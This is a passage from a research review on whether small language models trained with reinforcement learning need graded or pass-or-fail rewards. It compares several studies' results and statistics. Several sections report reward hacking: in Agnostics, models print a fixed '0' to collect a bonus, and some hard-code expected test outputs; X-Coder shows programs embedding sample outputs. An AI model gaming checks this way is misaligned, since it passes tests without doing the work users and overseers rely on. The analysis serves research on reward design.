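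The plain method was Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, with a binary reward. VinePPO and Progress Rewards added scores for individual steps. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning aimed for at least one success among N attempts, which should encourage varied answers. The success rate stayed at zero with all four methods, even though Prakash and Buvanesh ran the two step-level methods about five times longer than the others. All four did work on a graph with three branches of three nodes, where the base model began with a success rate of about 20%.

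Both step-level methods score a step by how much it raises the chance of eventual success. They estimate that chance before and after the step by sampling several continuations of the answer from each point. If no continuation succeeds, both estimates are zero and so is the score. The score is also usually zero when success is possible but rare. With three continuations from each point and a success rate of 0.5%, all six fail 97% of the time.

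Edit distance and the AIME milestones don't have this weakness, because they compare an answer with a known target. This could explain why partial credit worked for Clay and colleagues and failed on the graph task. Prakash and Buvanesh didn't try a reward based on the known path, such as the number of correct connections in the model's answer, so nobody has tested this explanation directly on their task.

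Another experiment by Prakash and Buvanesh shows that this can't be the whole explanation. They replaced the model that finishes the answers (the "prover") with stronger ones that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About half of the steps received non-zero scores with the weaker of these provers, and about 60% with the stronger. Training still failed, and the policy often ended up repeating characters or words. They suspect that the provers were too different from the policy. A step can help a strong model finish the path but be useless to a policy that can't continue from there. The policy needs partial credit for progress it can build on, and a non-zero score doesn't guarantee that.

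Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning failed for a different reason. When nearly every answer fails, its formula puts very large weights on the failures. Training so strongly against them made the model repeat the same characters. A stronger penalty for drifting from the initial model prevented this, but the model still learned nothing.

### Hundreds of flat steps, then a jump

The best evidence that a graded reward can get a model to start learning comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Its tasks come from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for these machines, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. In the HAS family of tasks, a program must accept a tape if it contains a given sequence of colours and reject it otherwise.

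The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. With 12,800 failures, its true success rate could still be above zero, but it was below about 0.023%, with 95% confidence. In one example, the untrained model wrote a program with invalid syntax, and its logic would have stopped the search as soon as a colour broke the pattern. The trained model's program returned to an earlier state and kept scanning.

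GRPO with a binary reward made no progress. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the model improved at first but stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs fully correct. A program can have a high pass rate here without being nearly correct, because one that rejects every tape passes every test where rejection is the right answer.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for its pass rate first and switched to the binary reward after this warm-up. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs were fully correct. Then that share suddenly rose to nearly 100%, and the final model solved every test problem.

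The number of samples helps explain this. Each step used 16 answers to each of 48 prompts, or 768 programs. Even if only 0.01% of them had been correct, the run would have produced about 35 correct programs in 450 steps, and each would have received the large advantage that GRPO gives to a rare success. The warm-up therefore only had to make correct programs common enough for a few to earn the binary reward, rather than teach the model the task.

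Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", meaning sudden generalization after a long period without visible progress. They saw the same pattern with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model and with programs that simulate bouncing balls. In the bouncing-ball runs, the base model could already solve some problems, and a binary reward alone produced a jump to about 70% around step 200. The jump therefore doesn't depend on the warm-up. On another Manufactoria family where the base model had a small chance of success, 100 steps of warm-up made later training on the binary reward faster and steadier than using the binary reward from the start.

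The recipe failed on a harder family called PREPEND, which asks for a program that puts a given sequence at the front of the tape. The pass rate rose a little and then stalled, and no program passed all its tests. The language can add colours only to the end of the tape, so a correct program has to add the new sequence and then move the original tape behind it. A program that only adds the sequence still passes a few special cases, such as an empty tape. Passing these cases may have earned the model credit without leading it to learn the second step, although Sun and colleagues conclude only that the method's success depends on the model's capacity and the difficulty of the task.

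### Partial credit for machine-learning agents

Partial credit suits programs that train other models, because they can fail at many points before they produce anything to score. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 12 data-science competitions from the benchmark MLEBench. A program that fails completely receives −10. The reward adds 0.1 for each stage that the program completes, such as importing its libraries, loading the data or training a model. A valid submission receives its competition score, generally between −1 and 1.

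To detect the stages, a separate, frozen copy of the base model inserts print statements into the program before it runs. If the policy wrote these statements itself, it could learn to print the messages without completing the stages. If the stage credits add to the −10, a program that crashes after five stages earns −9.5, which is more than one that crashes earlier but still far less than a valid submission.

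In a comparison on three of the competitions, average scores rose and levelled off sooner with partial credit. Runs that never produced a valid submission were more common without it. Yang and colleagues chose their 12 competitions because the base model could already produce a valid submission within 128 attempts, so the results apply to tasks where the model rarely succeeds, not to tasks where it never does. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a much smaller pilot, offers only weak support. It compared models on 20 prompts, and only the model trained with partial credit passed any test, on a single prompt.

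One of Yang and colleagues' runs also shows what a weak model may do when it can't manage the intended task. The competition asked for the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment. With only the final score as its reward, the policy ended up writing programs that ignored the training data and used no machine learning. They implemented the competition's own similarity formula and searched each test tweet for the phrase that scored best. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of loading the data correctly, a step that earns no credit when the reward is only the final score.

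### Easier examples as an alternative

Prakash and Buvanesh eventually got their model to solve the hard graphs without changing the binary reward, by making half of the training examples easier graphs with five branches of five nodes. Training on these smaller graphs transferred well to the hard ones. The weaker of their two provers, which was trained only on the smaller graphs, solved about 65% of the hard ones.

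Other easy graphs didn't help. When the easy half had only two branches, the model often learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. When it had five branches of two nodes each, the model learned to look up a single connection and never backtrack. In both cases the average reward levelled off near 0.5, the reward for solving all the easy graphs and none of the hard ones. Mixing all three easier types with the hard graphs did work, so a designer may not need to know in advance which type helps.

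Sun and colleagues found a similar contrast in Manufactoria. After some basic tasks, they trained the model on one of two task families of similar difficulty before moving on to HAS. The model went on to master HAS when the family required programs that match a colour pattern, but made little progress when it required programs that read the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. HAS requires finding a sequence on the tape, which is much like matching a pattern and has little to do with comparing numbers.

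*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why easy examples can be essential. It studies a very simple network, a single-layer linear Transformer, whose prompts describe two chains of nodes and name a starting node. The network must find the end of the chain that contains the starting node. An example is easy if the start is close to the end. With enough easy examples, RL on a binary reward teaches the network to walk along the chain one node at a time, and this also works over longer distances. As the share of easy examples vanishes, learning becomes infeasible, and even an exponentially long training run leaves the network's behaviour almost unchanged.

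Reward is common in this task because there are only two possible final answers, so a network that moves at random between the chains ends at the right one about half the time. Nearly every group of eight answers would include both right and wrong ones. But over a long random walk, the final result depends very little on any single step, so reinforcing the successful walks doesn't favour the right steps. On a short walk, one correct step can decide the result. A binary reward can therefore fail even when the initial success rate is high, if the successes come from guessing.

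Easier examples can also limit how many hard problems a model learns to solve. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected mathematics problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 gave no correct answer in 128 attempts. Problems that a model almost never solves are common. The same model failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the problems in one widely used training set. When they trained the model on 256 of the hard problems mixed with 256 that it solved about 30% of the time, its performance on the hard problems improved faster at first than when it trained on them alone, but levelled off lower. Adding problems that it solved about 60% of the time left it solving even fewer of the hard ones.

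Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference". RL improves a model fastest on problems where it already earns rewards, and because all problems share the same parameters, these improvements can hold back progress on others. In a test with one hard problem, adding an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one considerably. The effect of adding a closely related easy problem is unclear, because they report a slight speed-up in their text but, in a figure caption, slower learning than with the hard problem alone.

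These results are compatible with the success on graphs. Finding a path through a graph with five branches of five nodes requires the same procedure as finding one through ten branches of ten nodes, whereas two competition problems may share no method. For varied hard problems, a designer may be unable to find easier ones that teach the right procedure.

*POPE* keeps the reward binary and makes the hard problem itself easier. Qu and colleagues gave the model the first part of a written solution and asked it to continue, using the shortest opening from which it succeeded at least once. They trained on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings, and the model became better at solving the problems without help. On the hard problems, pass@8 was about 13% higher than with mixing in easy problems.

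The transfer seems to depend on the model working through the given opening again. When Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or rephrase any of the opening, performance improved on problems with openings but fell on the same problems without them. Like the AIME milestones, the method needs a written solution for each hard problem, but it doesn't need a judge to decide which steps deserve credit.

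## Do small and large models need different rewards?

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on four different rewards and concluded that the best reward depends on model size. The two smaller models did best with a staged reward and the largest with a graded one. The experiments above suggest a slightly different pattern, with partial credit for small models and pass-or-fail rewards for large ones, because small models usually succeed less often at the same task.

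### Four rewards for planning a trip

*Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes its task from TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a user might ask for a seven-day trip for two from Albuquerque through three cities in Texas, with a budget of $5,000, rooms that allow smoking and no flights. The model looks up flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions in a local database, then writes a day-by-day itinerary. The scorer checks whether the plan follows eight commonsense rules, such as never repeating a restaurant or inventing a hotel, and meets the user's explicit requests. A plan succeeds only if it passes every check. Even GPT-5 succeeded on only 21.2% of the queries in the paper's tests.

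Let c be the share of commonsense rules that a plan satisfies and h the share of the user's demands. C is 1 if c is 100% and 0 otherwise, H does the same for h, and S is 1 only if both C and H are 1. The four rewards are then:

- graded: c + h + C + H + S
- coarse graded: C + H + S
- binary: S
- staged: the graded reward for the first two of five passes through the training queries, the coarse one for the next two, and the binary one for the last.

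A plan that meets all four of a user's demands but visits one restaurant twice scores 2.875 out of 5 under the graded reward, 1 out of 3 under the coarse one and 0 under the binary one. If it also goes over budget, its scores are 1.625, 0 and 0. A perfect plan gets the maximum under every reward, so the rewards differ only in how they rank imperfect plans.

Before any fine-tuning, none of the three models succeeded more than 0.1% of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore began with SFT on 1,198 successful attempts by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They then ran GRPO with groups of eight on 1,000 synthetic queries and tested the results on 1,000 others. These are the success rates:

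| Model | After SFT | Graded | Coarse graded | Binary | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | **34.9%** |
| 3B | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | **49.9%** |
| 7B | 19.7% | **62.8%** | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that small models need guidance in stages because they have trouble identifying which of their many actions led to success. The 7B model can use the detailed feedback directly, and switching rewards partway only restricts it.

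### How much of the difference is noise?

With 1,000 test queries, each success rate has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. The difference between two such rates has an error of about 4 points. (The error may be somewhat smaller because all the models answered the same queries, but working that out would take the results for each query.)

At 1.5B, the staged reward beat the binary one by only 1.1 points and the graded one by 1.8. It beat the coarse reward by 4.8 points, slightly more than the error, but that doesn't show that small models need partial credit, since the binary reward beat the coarse one too. At 3B, all four rewards finished within 3.3 points of each other. The clearest gap is at 7B, where the graded reward beat the staged one by 5.8 points, though it beat the binary one by only 1.9.

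Wu and colleagues also conclude that a purely binary reward is suboptimal, because it was not the best at any of the three model sizes. But it was never far behind, and if all four rewards were equally good, a given one would come first at none of the three sizes 42% of the time by chance.

The sampling error accounts only for the choice of test queries. Training is also random, so two runs with the same reward can end at different success rates. Wu and colleagues report one result for each combination of reward and model size, so the amount of variation between runs is unknown.

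Zhu and colleagues, whose staged reward Wu and colleagues adapted, did repeat their runs. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on TravelPlanner with nearly the same four rewards. They ran each setup five times, for 500 steps and without SFT. The table gives the mean success rates with 95% confidence intervals, rounded to whole points.

| Model | Before RL | Graded | Coarse graded | Binary | Staged |
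|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0% | 40 ± 4 | 13 ± 23 | 0 | 27 ± 13 |
| 32B | 0.6% | 42 ± 8 | 44 ± 9 | 44 ± 14 | 47 ± 7 |

These intervals are for averages of five runs, so single runs vary more. The standard deviation between runs, calculated from the intervals, was about 3.5 points for the 8B model with the graded reward and between 6 and 11 points for the 32B model. If the runs of Wu and colleagues had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, two equally good rewards would still differ by 5.8 points or more about a quarter of the time. Their runs may have varied less, because they started from fine-tuned models. Still, a single pair of runs at 7B is weak evidence that graded rewards suit larger models better than staged rewards do.

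### The opposite ordering

In Zhu and colleagues' results, the two rewards also ranked in the opposite order. The smaller model did better with the graded reward than with the staged one. The larger model did best with the staged reward, although the staged reward's advantage there was not statistically significant.

The timing of the switch may explain some of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues gave the 8B model the graded reward for 100 steps, the coarse one for 300 and the binary one for 100. When they used the coarse reward from the start, three of the five runs collapsed, and with the binary reward all five did. The staged runs spent four-fifths of their steps on rewards that this model had trouble learning from. Wu and colleagues kept the graded reward for two-fifths of training, and their models already succeeded sometimes. Since neither team varied the switching point, their results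 can't show whether small models need staged rewards or just partial credit for long enough.

The binary reward failed completely in all five 8B runs, while the 32B model learned from every reward. This is the best evidence that models of different sizes need different rewards. The 32B model started with a success rate of 0.6%, so about 5% of its groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. The 8B model had no successes on the 1,000 test queries.

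However, Wu and colleagues' 1.5B model learned from a binary reward, although it had less than a fifth as many parameters as the 8B model that collapsed. It made little clear progress at first, but its success rate rose from 6.9% to 33.8%. SFT had raised its success rate enough for up to 44% of its groups to contain both successes and failures. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different model generations and training data, but it suggests that the starting success rate matters more than the number of parameters.

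Once the 8B model had a reward it could use, it nearly caught up with the 32B model. In longer runs with the graded reward, its success rate peaked at 56.4%, compared with 56.9% for the 32B model. It reached 90% of the larger model's peak with about 3.5 times less computation.

### Side effects and other choices

A reward that works well on the training task can make a model worse at other things. Wu and colleagues tested their models on seven sets of factual questions, which the models answered by searching Wikipedia. The average scores were:

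| Model | After SFT | Graded | Coarse graded | Binary | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 11.5% | 24.3% | **25.6%** | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| 3B | 30.7% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 31.6% | **35.0%** |
| 7B | 41.9% | 36.7% | **42.9%** | 38.7% | 41.1% |

The graded reward gave the 7B model its best result on TravelPlanner but lowered its average on the other questions from 41.9% to 36.7%. Scores fell on all seven question sets, and a 16-point drop on one set accounts for nearly half of the total loss. Wu and colleagues call this an "alignment tax" and attribute it to overly dense rewards, which they say fit the model too closely to travel planning.

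Density can't be the whole explanation. The binary reward also lowered the average, to 38.7%, while the coarse graded reward, which lies between the two in density, raised it slightly. At 1.5B, every reward improved on the SFT model, but the staged reward did so least. Choosing the staged reward for its lead of about one point on TravelPlanner would therefore mean losing several points elsewhere.

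Zhu and colleagues' longer runs also weaken the case against graded rewards. After 2,000 steps, both models had improved on most of the other tests, which covered planning, following instructions and customer-service tasks with tools. After 3,000 steps, the 8B model was still better than before RL on five of seven measures and slightly worse on the other two. These tests differ from factual questions, so the two sets of results are compatible, but a graded reward evidently doesn't have to damage a model's other abilities.

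Wu and colleagues similarly claim that small models need algorithms with extra exploration and large ones don't. They compared GRPO with two variants, DAPO and ARPO. DAPO discards groups in which every answer earns the same reward. ARPO starts extra branches partway through an attempt, at points where the model's next-token predictions are uncertain.

| Model and reward | GRPO | DAPO | ARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
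| 1.5B, coarse graded | 30.1% | 36.9% | 37.5% |
| 3B, coarse graded | 48.2% | 45.6% | 47.5% |
| 7B, graded | 62.8% | 58.4% | 58.3% |

ARPO's 7.4-point gain at 1.5B is larger than the gap between any two rewards at the same size. The gain disappeared at 3B, and at 7B both variants did worse than plain GRPO, while ARPO took about 50% more GPU time.

The baselines may exaggerate these differences. The GRPO baseline at 1.5B is the run that came last in the comparison of rewards, so a single unlucky run could account for both variants' gains. ARPO's lead over the staged reward with plain GRPO is only 2.6 points. At 7B the bias goes the other way, because Wu and colleagues used the reward that had just come first out of four, and some of its lead was probably luck. It is also unclear whether DAPO added any exploration, because they didn't sample new groups to replace the discarded ones, and groups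 with equal rewards contribute nothing to the update anyway.

The choice of training queries mattered much more than the choice of reward. With the staged reward, the 3B model reached 49.9% when trained on a mixture of easy, medium and hard queries, 45.3% when trained on easy queries alone, and 25.9% when trained on hard queries alone. Changing the reward moved the 3B model's result by at most 3.3 points. For a model that rarely succeeds, adjusting the difficulty of the queries may therefore help more than refining the reward.

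### Credit for near misses

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) also report in *ScopeIF* that a graded reward helps a smaller model more. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to follow instructions with several exact constraints, many of which apply to only part of the answer. For example, an instruction might limit each paragraph to three sentences.

They compared three rewards. The first is binary and pays only if the answer satisfies every constraint. The second is the share of constraints satisfied. The third also gives credit for near misses. If a measured value lies a distance d outside the permitted range, and s is the midpoint of that range, the near miss earns

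e^(−3d/s)

If the limit is 80 to 120 words, a 140-word answer gets a credit of e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. When a constraint applies to several parts of the answer, its credit is the geometric mean over the parts. The total reward is (m + g)/n, where m is the number of constraints satisfied, n is the number of constraints, and g is the average credit for the violated ones.

If the 140-word answer satisfies three other constraints, it earns 0 under the first reward, 0.75 under the second and 0.89 under this one. Because g is always below 1, no number of near misses can outweigh satisfying one more constraint.

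The average scores across four instruction-following tests were:

| Model | Before RL | All or nothing | Share satisfied | With near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.6% | 47.3% | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2% | 49.4% | 53.3% | 55.2% |

When the reward was the share of constraints satisfied, adding credit for near misses improved results by 2.8 points at 4B and 1.9 at 8B. Wen and colleagues suggest that smaller models may suffer more from sparse rewards and so benefit more from finer-grained ones.

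However, the conclusion depends on the baseline. The gain over the all-or-nothing reward, the sparsest of the three, was 5.5 points at 4B and 5.8 at 8B. If sparse rewards were a particular problem for the smaller model, its extra gain over the larger one should be clearest in this comparison.

The pattern also varies between tests. On IFHierBench, credit for near misses raised the share of constraints satisfied by 6.8 points at 4B and 1.0 at 8B. On the strict version of IFBench, it raised that share by 1.7 points at 4B and 4.1 at 8B. Because there is only one score for each reward and model size, a difference of 0.9 points between average gains could easily be due to chance.

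The two models were almost equally capable at the start, with average scores only 1.6 points apart. The experiment is good evidence that finer rewards help at both sizes, but it provides little evidence about whether weak models need them more.

### Strict formats and weak models

For a weak model, format rules can matter as much as how finely the reward grades the answer. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten pretrained models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics problems without SFT. They found that a strict format reward, such as one that requires the final answer in a box, discourages exploration and lowers a model's final performance. The effect was worst for models that followed instructions poorly at the start. Strict format rewards also often led models to overthink, or reason at needless length.

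Requiring a strict format lowers the rate at which a model earns rewards. Suppose a model solves 20% of problems but boxes only one answer in ten, regardless of whether the answer is correct. If the reward requires both, the success rate falls to 2%, and the share of groups of eight answers that contain both successes and failures falls from 83% to 15%. Most of the model's correct solutions then count as failures, so training makes them less likely whenever another answer in the group is both correct and boxed. Zeng and colleagues avoided this by rewarding only correctness, and gave simpler prompts to some of the models that had trouble with complex ones.

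Strict formatting rules may also have contributed to the collapse of the 8B model in *Planner-R1*. Zhu and colleagues required each itinerary in a fixed data format and gave zero reward to any plan that broke it, regardless of its content. Qwen3-8B delivered no valid plans before training. Wu and colleagues let their models write ordinary prose and had a separate model convert it. With this setup, Qwen2.5-7B satisfied 55.8% of the commonsense checks before SFT, although it almost never produced a fully successful plan.

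Zhu and colleagues' binary reward gave nothing to a plan in the wrong format, and nothing to a correctly formatted plan with one mistake. Their graded reward gave a correctly formatted plan some credit as soon as it satisfied any rule, so the 8B model could learn the format first. Small models may therefore seem to need partial credit partly because they still have to learn to write an answer that the scorer can parse.

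SFT can teach the format before RL begins, but Zeng and colleagues found that conventional SFT limited a model's exploration during RL and lowered its final performance. Wu and colleagues kept their SFT stage small to leave room for exploration. For a model that already produces readable answers some of the time, a more lenient scorer might be enough without SFT.

### Size as a stand-in for capability

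Parameter count is a particularly poor guide when the models come from different families. Zeng and colleagues measured average accuracy on a set of mathematics benchmarks before and after RL with the same binary reward:

| Model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v0.1-7B | 5.3% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 12.1% | 20.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% | 49.6% |
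| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3% | 55.2% |

The smallest Qwen model started with higher accuracy than a Llama model with sixteen times as many parameters, and Qwen-2.5-7B started well above the 24B Mistral model. A rule that assigned rewards by size would treat Mistral-v0.1-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B alike, although the Qwen model started with more than seven times the accuracy. Zeng and colleagues used the same reward for every model and matched the difficulty of the training problems to each one. They report that RL fails when the problems are too far from what the model can explore.

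The studies that compared rewards across model sizes can't separate the effect of size from the effect of starting ability, because the larger models also started with higher scores in each study. Wu and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues 4 to 8 billion, and Zhu and colleagues 8 and 32 billion. All the models they trained were Qwen models.

The AIME experiment by Clay and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of size from that of starting success rate, because SFT raised one model's starting success rate without changing its size, and credit for steps then no longer helped. This fits the failure of the 8B model and the success of the 1.5B model on TravelPlanner. A designer therefore has better reason to base the choice of reward on how many of the base model's sampled answers are correct, and how many the scorer can read, than on its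 parameter count. Size could still have its own effect, for instance if larger models learn more from each success, but none of these teams trained models of different sizes from the same starting success rate.

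## When does partial credit do worse than pass or fail?

Partial credit is meant for models that rarely succeed outright. Li and colleagues tested it on models that could already solve some of their training problems and found that it gave them no benefit by the end of training.

### The share of tests passed

Li and colleagues trained three models on 3,521 programming problems from coding contests and practice sites. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is not a reasoning model. The reward was binary in one set of runs and the share of tests passed in the other. All other settings were the same, with 768 updates and 16 answers to each of 64 problems per update. They used GRPO for all three models and repeated the comparison on the DeepSeek model with RLOO, which doesn't rescale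 the advantages.

The table gives the results on 403 later problems.

| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, graded | pass@16, binary | pass@16, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

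The graded reward scored higher in only one of the eight comparisons, by 0.3 points. However, the paper reports a single run for each reward in each row, so a gap of one or two points could be due to chance. The graded reward's pass@16 is lower in all four rows, but these results aren't independent, because the rows share the same test problems and two of them share a model. In the first row, the binary run solved 15 problems that the graded run didn't, and the graded run solved 8 that the binary run didn't. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The experiment is therefore good evidence that partial credit brought no large gain, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

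With GRPO, the DeepSeek model improved faster at first with partial credit than with the binary reward, but the binary run then caught up. With RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO enlarges the advantages of partly correct programs by dividing by the standard deviation while few programs pass fully.

Partial credit also did not help the model solve harder problems. The DeepSeek model, trained with GRPO, solved 2,650 training problems at least once under both rewards and 774 under neither. It solved only 97 under just one reward, split almost evenly between the two. If partial credit had made harder problems solvable, the partial-credit run should have solved many that the pass-or-fail run never did.

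Two refinements didn't help either. One gave more weight to tests that other models often fail, imitating a reward that Xiaomi used for its MiMo model but didn't fully publish. It reached 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16. The other, the team's staged reward, reached 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as the binary reward.

### Many scores, little direction

Li and colleagues found that programs often passed some of their tests but not all. This ruled out one possible explanation, that the graded reward was almost binary in practice. Among the groups in which rewards differed, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, and 47.2% of the individual scores were strictly between 0 and 1.

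They then asked whether those scores push the model towards correct programs. They took an early checkpoint from the graded run with the DeepSeek model and looked at problems for which none of the 16 sampled programs passed every test. A binary reward teaches nothing there, so partial credit should have its biggest advantage. For 392 of these problems, they obtained a correct program from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They applied one small GRPO update based on the 16 wrong programs and measured how much it changed the log-probability of the correct one:

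Δ = log π_after(correct program) − log π_before(correct program)

The change was close to zero. The updates had a direction, but it was mostly unrelated to the correct program.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let sᵢ be the amount by which a small push towards wrong program i also raises the log-probability of the correct program. For a small step size η, the total change is about η times the sum of Aᵢsᵢ, where Aᵢ is the program's advantage. GRPO's advantages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within a group, so for a group of G programs

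Δ ≈ η · G · ρ · σₛ

where σₛ is the standard deviation of the sᵢ and ρ is the correlation, within the group, between a program's score and its sᵢ. The number of different scores doesn't appear in the formula. A reward can give sixteen programs sixteen different scores and still teach nothing about the correct one if the higher-scoring programs are no closer to it than the others.

Li and colleagues give an example of misleading partial-credit scores. The task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12345. One program multiplies everything together and divides by each number in turn. The product becomes enormous, and the program runs out of time after passing 84% of the tests. Another program is a better starting point for a correct solution, but it contains a logical error and passes fewer tests. The training update therefore makes the first program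 more likely and the second less likely.

To find out how common such cases are, the team had DeepSeek-R1 compare every wrong program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct one and needed only a small repair, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, was too slow, or relied on tricks that happened to fit the tests. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 36.5% of those, the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. With a score unrelated to the labels, this would happen about 50% of the time if the two kinds were equally common and never tied. The pass rate therefore seems to be only a weak indicator of how close a program is to a correct one.

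Li and colleagues also report that 57.4% of the groups had a conflict, meaning that at least one harmful program had a positive advantage and at least one helpful program had a negative one. This number is less informative, because conflicts can be common even when the pass rate is a fairly good guide. If a group has eight programs of each kind, and the pass rate independently puts each one on the right side of the average 80% of the time, the group has a 69% chance of a conflict. The share of groups with a conflict also depends on the judge. With GPT-5.4 in place of DeepSeek-R1, it fell to between 21.5% and 26.6%, depending on the instructions, while the share of groups with a harmful program on top stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%.

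The measurement of Δ is better evidence, but it also has gaps. The team tracked only one correct program per problem, so they might have missed an update that favoured a different correct solution. As a comparison, they added a rewritten version of the correct program to each group, and the probability of the tracked program rose noticeably. This shows that the method can detect progress, but training on a near copy of the tracked program was almost bound to raise its probability. The near-zero result is also hard to reconcile with the faster start under GRPO. Perhaps partial credit first teaches general habits, such as reading the input properly, that help on other problems.

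Partial credit can also weaken the signal in groups that do contain a success. Suppose one program in sixteen passes every test, seven pass 80% of the tests, and eight pass none. With a binary reward, the correct program has an advantage of 3.87 and each of the others has −0.26. With the pass rate as the reward, the correct program has an advantage of 1.42 and each of the seven partly correct programs has 0.93, so the advantages of those seven add up to more than four times that of the correct one. This may do little harm if they are all one repair away from working, but if they are all versions of the same slow method, the update mostly reinforces that method.

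### A similar result at 24 billion parameters

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on reasoning models, describes a similar comparison on a larger model. Mistral's usual reward for code was 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer, plus 0.9 only if the program passed all 20 randomly chosen tests. Training discarded any group of answers that all earned the same reward. This wasted many answers because contest problems are hard, so the team tried a reward proportional to the share of tests passed.

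In a 250-step run with a 24-billion-parameter model, the proportional reward cut the discarded data to a third and made training faster. But the final model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, and its answers lengthened more slowly. Mistral's researchers suspect that partial rewards give a false signal to incorrect solutions and vary with minor differences between programs.

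This result suggests that GRPO's normalization isn't the only source of the problem, because Mistral rescaled advantages across a whole minibatch rather than within each group. Groups with tiny differences in score therefore had less influence on the update than groups with large ones. The evidence is thin, since the gap is small and the report describes only one such comparison. The comparison also favours the binary reward, because it matches the number of steps and each binary step used more sampled answers. The proportional reward might look better with the same amount of computing.

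### A bonus for programs that merely run

The damage was much clearer in *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to solve contest problems in less common programming languages, such as Lua and Fortran. Its standard reward was binary. Two extra runs with Qwen3-4B and Lua also gave 0.2 to any program that finished without an error but printed a wrong answer. This was sensible, because a model has to learn to write working Lua before it can solve problems in it.

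The model learned to collect the 0.2 bonus, and its reward from the bonus rose faster than its reward from correct solutions. In many of the answers that the team inspected, the model called its answer a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". On 105 held-out problems, the two models trained with the bonus solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for the model trained on pass or fail. On a separate benchmark they scored 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0%, but two other pass-or-fail runs scored 19.9% and 21.6% there, so most of that gap may be noise. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues saw a similar problem when they rewarded programs for passing only the tests shown in the prompt, because models tended to hard-code the expected outputs.

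GRPO's normalization can make a bonus of 0.2 for a program that runs count as much as the full reward of 1. If one of the 32 programs sampled for a problem runs and the other 31 crash, the one that runs gets the same advantage as it would if it were correct. On problems that the model never solves, this bonus is the only reward it gets.

Normalization isn't the only reason the model gave up on hard problems. Let p be the chance that an honest attempt is correct, and r the chance that it runs without an error, whether or not the answer is right. An honest attempt earns p + 0.2(r − p) on average, while a program that prints "0" earns 0.2 nearly every time. Trying to solve the problem pays better only if

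p > (1 − r)/4

If 60% of honest programs run without an error, the model has to solve the problem more than 10% of the time before honesty pays. If 90% of them run, 2.5% is enough. A weak model is worse off on both counts, because it solves fewer problems and its programs crash more often. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved about 11% of the Lua problems in the benchmark, and its chance on many individual problems must have been much lower. (Whether stronger models are better at finding such loopholes is a separate question.)

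### A model for which shortcuts didn't pay

A graded reward doesn't always lead to this. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used artificial problems to train models for programming contests, first by SFT and then by RL. In RL, an answer earned −2 if it contained no working code, 0 if the program compiled but passed no tests, and otherwise 5 times the share of tests passed.

The team then inspected 700 answers that an RL-trained model gave to benchmark problems and found shortcuts in 60 of them (8.6%). In 56 cases the program contained the sample inputs and outputs from the problem statement, and in 4 it printed a constant or a similar guess. All but one of these programs failed every hidden test, and the one that passed also contained a correct general solution. The shortcuts therefore added almost nothing to the model's scores.

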